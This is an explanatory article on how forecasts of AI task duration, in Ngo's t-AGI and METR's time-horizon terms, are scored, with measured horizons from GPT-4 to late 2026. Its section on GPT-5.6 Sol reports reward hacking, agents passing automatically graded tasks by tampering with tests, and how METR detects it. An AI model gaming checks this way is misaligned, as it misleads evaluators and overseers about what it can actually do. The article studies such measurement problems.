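# Dated forecasts of how long a task AI can do, and how they turned out

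## What a forecast in task-duration terms claims and how it is scored

A forecast in task-duration terms predicts that by the end of a certain year, AI systems will manage tasks that take a person a given length of time, such as an hour, a day or a month. Forecasters have published such predictions since 2023. Earlier forecasts usually named a single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody can check an AGI forecast before that year arrives, and even then people may disagree about whether a particular system counts. A forecast of rising task lengths can be checked along the way. If a forecaster expects one-hour tasks in 2025 and one-day tasks in 2027, people can check the first prediction at the end of 2025.

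Forecasters use two measures of how long a task AI can do. One is t-AGI, a definition that the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). The other is the time horizon, a statistic introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The two measures can differ a great deal, but it is easy to mistake a forecast on one for a forecast on the other because both express ability in units of human time.

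### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo argued that a binary threshold for AGI makes less sense the closer AI gets to it, and that a continuous scale would be better. He calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who are given time t to do the task. His examples of t range from one second to one year.

| t | Some of the tasks on which a t-AGI would have to beat most experts |
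|---|---|
| 1 second | Quick trivia, recognising objects in images, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, blurring a photograph in an image editor |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion, therapy |
| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
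| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything, since people can usually split longer projects into parts |

The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo leaves out how long the AI runs and how many copies run, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will nearly always do it cheaply.

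Ngo's reasons for tracking task length are mostly about training. Staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from its training data, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and more calendar time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases a similar argument on the observation that AI agents (models that act through software tools) seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step.

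Commenters under Ngo's post raised two difficulties. The first was that a physicist can answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only after decades of study, which the one second doesn't include. Ngo said he was uncertain about this, and thought one would have to cherry-pick the questions. The second was that tasks that take a person equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter thought language models could soon do the summary and would never do the invention. Ngo granted that AI will not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expects it to happen closer together in time than one would otherwise think. A forecast in t-AGI terms depends on his being right about that.

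### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled an original suite of 170 tasks, including picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds) and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics processors (eight hours). The longest task takes 30 hours. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Where METR had no usable timings, it estimated the length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite.

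Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives its steepness, β, and the horizon, h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/β) if the logarithms are natural.

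A hypothetical model with h of one hour and β of 1 would pass half of the one-hour tasks, a third of the two-hour tasks and two thirds of the half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. A flatter curve would widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks with different results. On tasks near its horizon, the agent that METR built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third,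 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time comes from a separate step. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. Because the release date is not used to estimate the horizon, the method does not force the points to lie near a straight line, and the fact that they do is a finding about the models. The straight-line trend also makes the measure attractive to forecasters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

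### One hour on each scale

The yardsticks differ first in their range of tasks. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work, including therapy and negotiation. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Success rates can differ widely even within one line of work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve its models.

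This difference has mattered more since reasoning models appeared, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it to do this by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a checker is easy to build, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's original tasks are also easy to check, so a faster rise in time horizons is good evidence about software but weaker evidence about t-AGI.

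METR also fixes a success rate, at 50% or 80%, which Ngo's definition does not. It requires only that a t-AGI outperform most experts on most tasks, so the system could fail often at a task if most experts fail more often.

Ngo and METR also use experts differently. Ngo requires the AI to do better than most experts manage in time t. In METR's method, experts set the length of the task and help set the pass mark, and the AI only has to reach that mark. The length depends heavily on who the experts are. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, a difference of two to four doublings in the length of the same job. METR's lengths are close to what a new hire or a freelancer would need.

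The last difference is between working hours and clock hours. METR counts working time, so its month is 167 hours. Ngo does not say in his post which he means. A calendar month has about 730 hours, more than two doublings above the working month, and a 24-hour day is three times as long as a working day. Ngo hints at working time in a comment that puts a day at 10,000 seconds. To the nearest power of ten, that fits an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds) but not a 24-hour one (86,400). Kwa and colleagues also read his month as 167 working hours, which seems sensible.

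An agent that passes half of METR's one-hour tasks but is poor at diagnosis, legal opinions and therapy has a one-hour 50% horizon and is far from being a one-hour AGI. It falls short even if the comparison is restricted to software, because it still fails half of a set of tasks that, for the most part, some professional has completed. A one-hour AGI could in principle lack a one-hour software horizon, since "most cognitive tasks" could leave software out, but in practice it is much harder to build than an agent with that horizon. Kwa and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they say that their forecast concerns a one-month horizon on software tasks and not a one-month AGI. If measured horizons fall short of a t-AGI forecast, the forecast was very probably too optimistic, but if they reach it, the forecast has only passed an easier test than the one its author set.

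### Four scores

The error in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the measured horizon divided by the forecast horizon. A score of +1 means the measured horizon was twice the forecast, −1 means it was half, and 0 means the forecast was exact. The score uses a logarithm because horizons range from seconds to many hours, and a one-hour miss is large for a ten-minute forecast but small for a ten-hour one.

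The error in months is the time between the forecast date for reaching a given horizon and the date the measured trend reached it. If the doubling time is constant, this equals the error in doublings times the doubling time.

Suppose a forecaster says at the end of December that the 50% horizon will be 4 hours a year later. The measured horizon turns out to be 8 hours, and horizons have been doubling every four months. The error is log2(8/4), or one doubling. The trend passed 4 hours at the end of August, four months earlier than forecast. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, the same error would have equaled seven months. Under superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before, a fixed doubling time converts doublings to months incorrectly, so one has to look up the date the trend actually crossed 4 hours.

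Many forecasters give an interval as well as a central figure, and the third score is whether the result fell inside that interval. In the example, the result would have fallen inside an interval of 2 to 10 hours but outside one of 3 to 6 hours. A hit is weak evidence of a good forecast if the interval was very wide. A single miss is also weak evidence of a bad forecast, since one in five results should fall outside a well-judged 80% interval.

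The pace multiplier suits scenarios that date a whole sequence of events. It is the length of the scenario's timeline completed so far, divided by the time that has actually passed. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. The invented forecaster expected AI to take twelve months to reach 4-hour tasks, but it took eight, so the multiplier is 1.5.

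All four scores use as the measured value the longest horizon METR has published for a model released by the target date. This can understate the frontier because METR does not test every model. In spring 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a figure. Scores given in early December 2026 to forecasts for the end of that year are also provisional.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how uncertainty in the human timings affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Errors in how METR timed its professionals could therefore account for all of a one-doubling miss, as in the example, but they would affect a forecast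 of the growth rate less.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Even if he is right, a forecast's error in doublings still measures distance on METR's scale, but it should not be treated as an amount of capability.

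### Forecasts that nobody can score

Some forecasts omit information that the arithmetic requires, most often the task suite. Nguyen and Fithian formally define a horizon for a model together with a distribution of tasks, so the horizon is undefined without that distribution. The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the estimated doubling time. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got 143 days on their own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software projects. Horizons also shifted somewhat when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on TH1.1, the second version of its suite.

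A forecast is also hard to score if it omits the success rate. Suppose a forecast says "AI will do four-hour tasks by December," and that December the best model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. The forecast was one doubling too low if it meant a 50% success rate, and 1.3 doublings too high if it meant 80%.

A well-specified forecast can also exceed what the tasks can measure. The tasks in METR's first two suites stop at about 30 hours, and METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. A model past that point can be scored only as "at least 16 hours". That score shows that a forecast of 4 hours was at least two doublings too low, but it cannot settle a forecast of 40 hours. Adding longer tasks only partly solves this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds far longer tasks, according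 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a forecast made on the old suite does not carry over directly to the new one, and, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate among newly built tasks.

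## What was measured between 2023 and November 2026

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, whose 50% time horizon METR now estimates at about 4 minutes. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon METR's latest results place at about a working week, according to press accounts. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold in three and a half years, or a little over nine doublings. METR changed its tasks twice during that time and once corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so it did not measure the two models in the same way.

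The original paper by Kwa and colleagues gives the earliest published value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For the models of spring and summer 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures at both success rates. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, read several values off METR's chart in April 2026, after the correction. The best 50% horizons were as follows.

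| Model | Release | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | about 4 min | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | TH1.1 | 40 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.0 | about 50 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1, before correction | 1 h | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 h 50 min | – |
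| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1, before correction | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1, before correction | 5 h 20 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | TH1.1 | about 6 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | 12 h (interval 5 to 66 h) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | early 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 h (interval 8.5 to 55 h) | about 4 h |
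| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | TH2 | about a working week | – |

The 80% value for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's original study found that 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. The ratio is similar for the later models, at 4.6 for o3, 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 4 for Mythos Preview. When a forecast concerns 80% success and only a 50% value is available, dividing that value by five therefore gives a tolerable approximation. For these three models, it would have been off by no more than a third of a doubling. The same rule gives GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of about eight hours, though this is an estimate, not a measurement.

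The size of a gain can also depend on the success rate at which the horizon is measured. Between o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by half and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

Kwa and colleagues assembled TH1.0 from two existing sets of tasks and 66 new short ones. RE-Bench, the smaller of the existing sets, consists of research problems in machine learning, and HCAST consists of software, machine learning and security tasks of widely varying length. Most of the tasks that determined the horizon took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Only 14 of the 170 tasks took longer. The shortage of long tasks did not matter while the best models had horizons under an hour, but by the end of 2025 their horizons were approaching the lengths at which TH1.0 had few tasks.

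In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them estimated at eight hours or more. The additional long tasks came from HCAST, and METR had left them out of the original paper until they passed its quality checks. It also rewrote or dropped tasks that had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or that an agent could easily pass without doing the intended work. At the same time it moved its experiments from Vivaria, software it had written in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

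GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 137 minutes on TH1.0 to 214 minutes on TH1.1, an increase of 56%, or 0.64 doublings, although the model had not changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from about 50 minutes to 60, only a quarter of a doubling. The new suite therefore raised the measured growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 as well as both models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 2.7 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on TH1.0 and 3.6 times on TH1.1.

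METR described the new suite as an improvement worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The change is slight for the trend over several years, but it can determine whether a single forecast looks too high or too low. A forecast of a three-hour horizon for August 2025 would have been 0.4 doublings too high against GPT-5's TH1.0 value and a quarter of a doubling too low against its first TH1.1 value. Both figures remain in circulation. A 2026 copy of METR's tracker uses the TH1.1 suite for its current chart but still gives GPT-5 "around 2 hours and 17 minutes" in an explanation further down.

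It is fairest to score a forecast with a value from the suite its author had in mind, as long as METR kept measuring on that suite. METR calculated TH1.0 values only for models released up to November 2025, so a TH1.0 forecast for 2025 can be scored on TH1.0, but one for 2026 needs a value from TH1.1 or TH2. GPT-5's shift suggests allowing about two thirds of a doubling for that change of suite. If the forecaster predicted growth from a stated starting value, the start and end values should come from the same suite, since otherwise the change of tasks would count as progress.

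Forecasts made in 2023 predate all three task suites. The corrected TH1.1 values are the best test of them for dates up to early 2026, because TH1.1 has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones than TH1.0.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected what it called a regularization mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a site that collects material on METR's tests.

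Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a fit's parameters from taking extreme values. Penalising β, the steepness of METR's curve, makes the curve flatter. Too flat a fit would inflate the horizons of recent models and hardly change those of older ones. For example, suppose a model passes 90% of half-hour tasks. Its horizon, the task length at which its curve falls to 50%, is 7.8 hours if β is 0.8 and 9.4 hours if β is 0.75, so correcting β from 0.75 to 0.8 shortens the horizon by 17%. A weaker model that passes half of the half-hour tasks has a half-hour horizon at either steepness.

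A strong model's 50% point is far from the short tasks that supply much of the data, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with that distance. The estimate is also sensitive to other fitting choices, which Alexander Barry of METR examined later that month.

The January values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction. Subtracting the full 20% would bring GPT-5 to 2 hours 51 minutes and Opus 4.5 to 4 hours 16 minutes, so the corrected values should lie between those and the figures in the table. Lee gives a round figure of three hours for GPT-5. For the end of 2025, the record can't show whether a forecast was closer than about a third of a doubling to 5 hours 20 minutes.

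### The ceiling of TH1.1

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or more. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and harder ones it cannot, so that the curve has data on both sides of the 50% point. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little data to set an upper bound on its ability.

METR attempts each task six times with each agent, so five tasks yield 30 attempts. These provide less information than 30 independent attempts would, because an agent often passes or fails a given task every time. Suppose the horizon depended on those five tasks alone, and one agent passed three of them while another passed two. Their success rates at that length would be 60% and 40%, and with a β of 0.8 the first agent's horizon would be 2.8 times as long as the second's. METR fits its curve to all the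 tasks, which makes the difference smaller, but for the strongest models the shorter tasks provide little information about where the curve falls.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, and extends about twice as far above the central value as below it on a logarithmic scale. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 appeared to double the horizon of GPT-5.2 within two months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact, and he was right about that one step, because one doubling is well within the noise. Showing whether the growth had continued would require testing several models on a new suite.

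Metavert, citing an article in The Decoder, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and called this "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR added the model to its tracker on 8 May 2026, with its warning about readings above 16 hours.

METR already called TH1.1 nearly saturated in its progress report for December to February, only weeks after introducing it. As a result, forecasts about the spring and summer of 2026 can be compared only with a lower bound, not a central estimate.

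### Cheating and the three values of GPT-5.6 Sol

Because a program marks the attempts, an agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR searches for it after every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers then decide which results to change. It is not always clear what counts as reward hacking. Metavert recounts that in January 2026 researchers documented agents that lost marks for aiming at a score threshold, although the instructions had told them to reach it.

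METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and gave three values, because the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. It did not consider the figures robust. In principle, an analyst can count a cheating attempt as a failure because the agent did not do the work, count it as a success because the scoring program passed it, or exclude it and use only the honest attempts.

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and four fail. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If β is 0.8 and the curve passes through that point, the horizon is 5.5, 11 or 27 hours respectively. The same ten attempts can therefore give horizons more than two doublings apart.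 Near the ceiling, where METR has few long tasks, a handful of attempts can change the horizon this much.

Forecasters who wrote that AI would do a four-hour task presumably meant without cheating, so the value that counts cheating as failure is closest to what they predicted. That value may still be too low, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the work properly. If agents cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them, leaving those attempts out could make the value too high, because it removes likely failures. If a forecast is right under one of Sol's values and wrong under another, it is better left undecided for that model.

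### TH2

METR published its third suite, which has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research and development, in a post whose title ends with "are getting harder to measure".

Press accounts give only one task length for a TH2 result, and it is a round figure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's working month of 167 hours implies a week of just under 40 hours. Faisal mentions no success rate, so reading the week as a 50% horizon assumes that METR followed its usual practice. If "about a week" covers anything from 30 to 50 hours, the rounding adds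 as much as 0.4 doublings of uncertainty to every score that uses the figure. METR's statistical interval and the change of suite add further uncertainty.

The figure fits the rest of the record. If Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from February to September, it would have reached 46 hours. Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of model capability. His estimate is only weak confirmation, because it extends a relation between capability scores and task length beyond the range where METR could measure horizons reliably.

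Timing people is the hard part of a suite with such long tasks, because several professionals have to attempt each task and some fail after days of work. Newsroom America describes tasks "estimated" to take people far longer, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to estimating difficulty and to baselining, METR's word for timing people. Errors in the human times directly change a model's horizon, so it matters how much of the new range is based on estimates.

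Using METR's published time-horizon data, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, or roughly half a doubling. METR's average leaves out people who gave up, even after ten hours, which makes a hard task look shorter than it is. The effect is likely to grow with task length, since more people fail at long tasks.

ErnestScribbler could not test for a different bias, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, so the latest models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and horizons would have grown faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for this.

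In October Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of such diagnostics, which help in judging whether a one-week horizon on TH2 is on the same scale as GPT-4's four minutes.

For forecasts about the end of 2026, the provisional value to use is 40 hours on TH2, with TH1.1's 16 hours as a floor.

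### Tasks that need judgment

METR also gave the models tasks that it has no automatic way to check. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, presents both tasks as relevant to automating AI research.

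Neither result can be placed on the time-horizon scale. A researcher might need days to design a good evaluation, but if no model produces a useful one, METR learns only that the task is too hard for every model it tried. A count of zero useful designs would not show whether these models came closer than earlier ones. The philosophy task is more informative because people did it too, which gives a measured gap that later models can narrow. Two tasks are a small sample of work that requires judgment, and in the design task METR's own staff decided what was useful. But they build evaluations for a living, so a unanimous rejection is hard to dismiss.

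Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the outcome. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

METR had earlier evidence of the same weakness within software. In the original study, agents did much worse on less structured tasks than on tidy ones. Their results also dropped substantially in later work when METR judged the whole product rather than only whether it passed automatic tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* covered code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All of it passed the tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half. OpenAI's internal figures suggest the same weakness, with agents completing 46% of its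 two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

The tasks in TH1.1 are also self-contained. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa observed that most projects that take people months require working with others, and that METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between an AI and a person. He asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project without feedback. He concluded that there was no right answer, because none of METR's tasks distinguished the two.

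Results on TH2's checkable tasks can fully confirm a forecast about software horizons, regardless of how the models perform in philosophy. The judgment tasks bear directly on a forecast made in t-AGI terms, because Ngo's examples of a day's work include reviewing a scientific paper, and part of that job is similar to scoring arguments.

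## Ngo's and Kokotajlo's forecasts of 2023

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, published in May 2023, Ngo defined t-AGI and judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and "a couple of years off" from being one-hour AGIs. He also listed things that he thought more likely than not by the end of 2025. Most of these forecasts don't specify how long the work would take a human. AI would do better than most peer reviewers, write publishable 50,000-word books, generate coherent five-minute films, and design, code and distribute whole apps. The only one that gives a length is that neural networks would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The best humans would still be better, though much slower, at writing novels, making scientific breakthroughs and robustly pursuing a plan over several days.

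For most items, Ngo's own guess was about two years, but he allowed 2.75 because other people would apply different standards. He also said he had thought of the framework two years earlier and would not have shared it if he had changed his mind since, so its apparent success up to 2023 is weak evidence for it.

### One-hour AGI in a couple of years

By about mid-2025, a couple of years after May 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 had 50% horizons of an hour or more on METR's software tasks, so an easier version of the forecast came true on time. Ngo's own version almost certainly did not, because it covers most cognitive tasks, not just software.

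The best evidence from outside programming comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The median task takes a person about 112 seconds. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, people complete about 73% of the tasks, and the best systems of spring 2025 completed a little over 40%. Ngo's examples of one-hour tasks include online errands. His definition requires only "most cognitive tasks", so a system could be bad at errands and still qualify. But a system that does worse than ordinary people on two-minute tasks is unlikely to beat experts on hour-long ones.

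An online explainer, *What is the t-AGI framework?*, rates the systems of spring 2025 more generously, as one-minute AGI and "close to" one-hour AGI. It cites no test for either rating, and it puts one-hour AGI a few years away, based on METR's seven-month doubling time. Going from one minute to one hour takes 5.9 doublings, so at that rate systems that were at one minute in spring 2025 would reach one hour in late 2028. On those figures, Ngo's forecast was about three years too early.

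### Any computer task that takes ten minutes

Ngo's ten-minute forecast is much stronger than a forecast of ten-minute AGI. A ten-minute AGI has to beat most experts at most tasks, while his forecast requires AI to beat everyone at every task done on a computer. Ngo expected that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. By this rule of thumb, an AGI for tasks of nearly 17 hours (100 times ten minutes) would meet his forecast for the end of 2025, though a less capable system might be enough.

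Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on whether it would happen in a market called *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. The market's creator promised to collect counterexamples in January 2026 and judge them personally. Scheduling a meeting by email and finding data on mortality by age in Cambodia would count as computer tasks, but impersonating someone on a video call would not. The price, which can be read as a probability, was 25% in a copy of the market from January 2025 and 14% in one from that August. On 17 January 2026 the creator settled the market as NO without publishing reasons.

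One person's judgement is weak evidence, but it would have been hard to reach a different one. A single good counterexample is enough to refute the forecast, and some exist almost by definition. On a second market about the same forecast, Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, a trader proposed the task of typing one's best guess at where the US President is right now, which no AI could do better than the President's own staff. A programmer gave a more ordinary example, adding an autosave feature to some table filters, which had taken five to ten minutes. The programmer thought that no model of the time could have done it, because the job depended on knowing the codebase.

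Epoch AI makes the same point about email. Current models write a decent message faster than any person, but they often don't know the recipient's schedule, what was discussed last week, or whether the recipient wants the job on offer. Much office work takes ten minutes only because the worker already has this kind of context, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require.

Reliability is a further obstacle, even within software. Epoch AI estimates that requiring 99% success instead of 50% shortens a model's time horizon roughly a hundredfold. Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, would then have a 99% horizon of about three minutes. This figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure success rates that high. It still implies that models were well short of doing "any task" that takes ten minutes, even in their strongest domain.

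A comparison with ordinary human performance on short computer tasks is more informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best OSWorld score rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% at the end of 2025. The median prediction of 421 forecasters had been 60%. On average, then, AI had caught up with people on tasks of about two minutes. AI and people may still fail on different tasks, and matching the human average is far from beating everyone.

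The comparison is also a little uncertain because the benchmark changed. According to the discussion under Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, the organisers had moved to a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about eight points higher on it than on the original, and an OpenAI agent scored about five points lower.

No version of OSWorld specifically tests ten-minute tasks. The tasks in the first version are too short, while the median task of the 108 in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person about 1.6 hours (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*).

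### How horizons differ by domain

A method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) can convert the late-2025 score into a rough horizon. METR took nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate human times, and fitted the same kind of curve as in its original study. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls off with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks, so that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

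A score of 72.6% means odds of 2.65 to 1 in favour of success, which fall to even when task length doubles 1.6 times. If every OSWorld task had the median length of 112 seconds, the 50% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, would be just under six minutes. METR also lengthens the human times to allow for people's failures, which raises the estimate to about eight minutes. Taking eight points off the score, in case the revised benchmark is easier, lowers the six-minute estimate to below four. So AI's 50% horizon on computer tasks at the end of 2025 was somewhere between four and eight minutes. Ngo had predicted that AI would beat everyone on all ten-minute computer tasks.

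The software horizon was about 40 to 80 times longer. Earlier in the year, METR had similarly found that horizons on OSWorld and WebArena (a benchmark of website tasks) were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

| Domain | 50% horizon in METR's 2025 study | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
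| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | on a different measure | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

METR put computer use about two years behind the intellectual domains. At four months per doubling, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the gap in task length. Clumsy tooling is one possible cause, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that this fully explained the lag, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure.

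These estimates are noisy. OSWorld published no task-level scores that METR could use, and Thomas Kwa timed himself on the questions for one mathematics benchmark. METR also expects real work to be harder than any benchmark in the same field, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. Management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely feature in any of the nine benchmarks. The study therefore probably overstates how far AI had progressed across "most cognitive tasks".

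For Ngo's forecast, the differences between domains matter more than the noise. A t-AGI has to succeed at most tasks, so its t depends on progress in the domains where AI performance is middling, and the best domain has little effect.

### Plans over several days

Ngo's forecast that the best humans would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days held up. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, but the record on software tasks is enough to judge it by. At the end of 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about six hours, for GPT-5.2, and two working days are 16 hours. Ngo also wrote "robustly", which calls for a success rate higher than 50%. GPT-5.2's 80% horizon would have been a little over an hour, if the usual fivefold ratio between the two horizons held. Planning in the wider world also offers less feedback than a programming task does.

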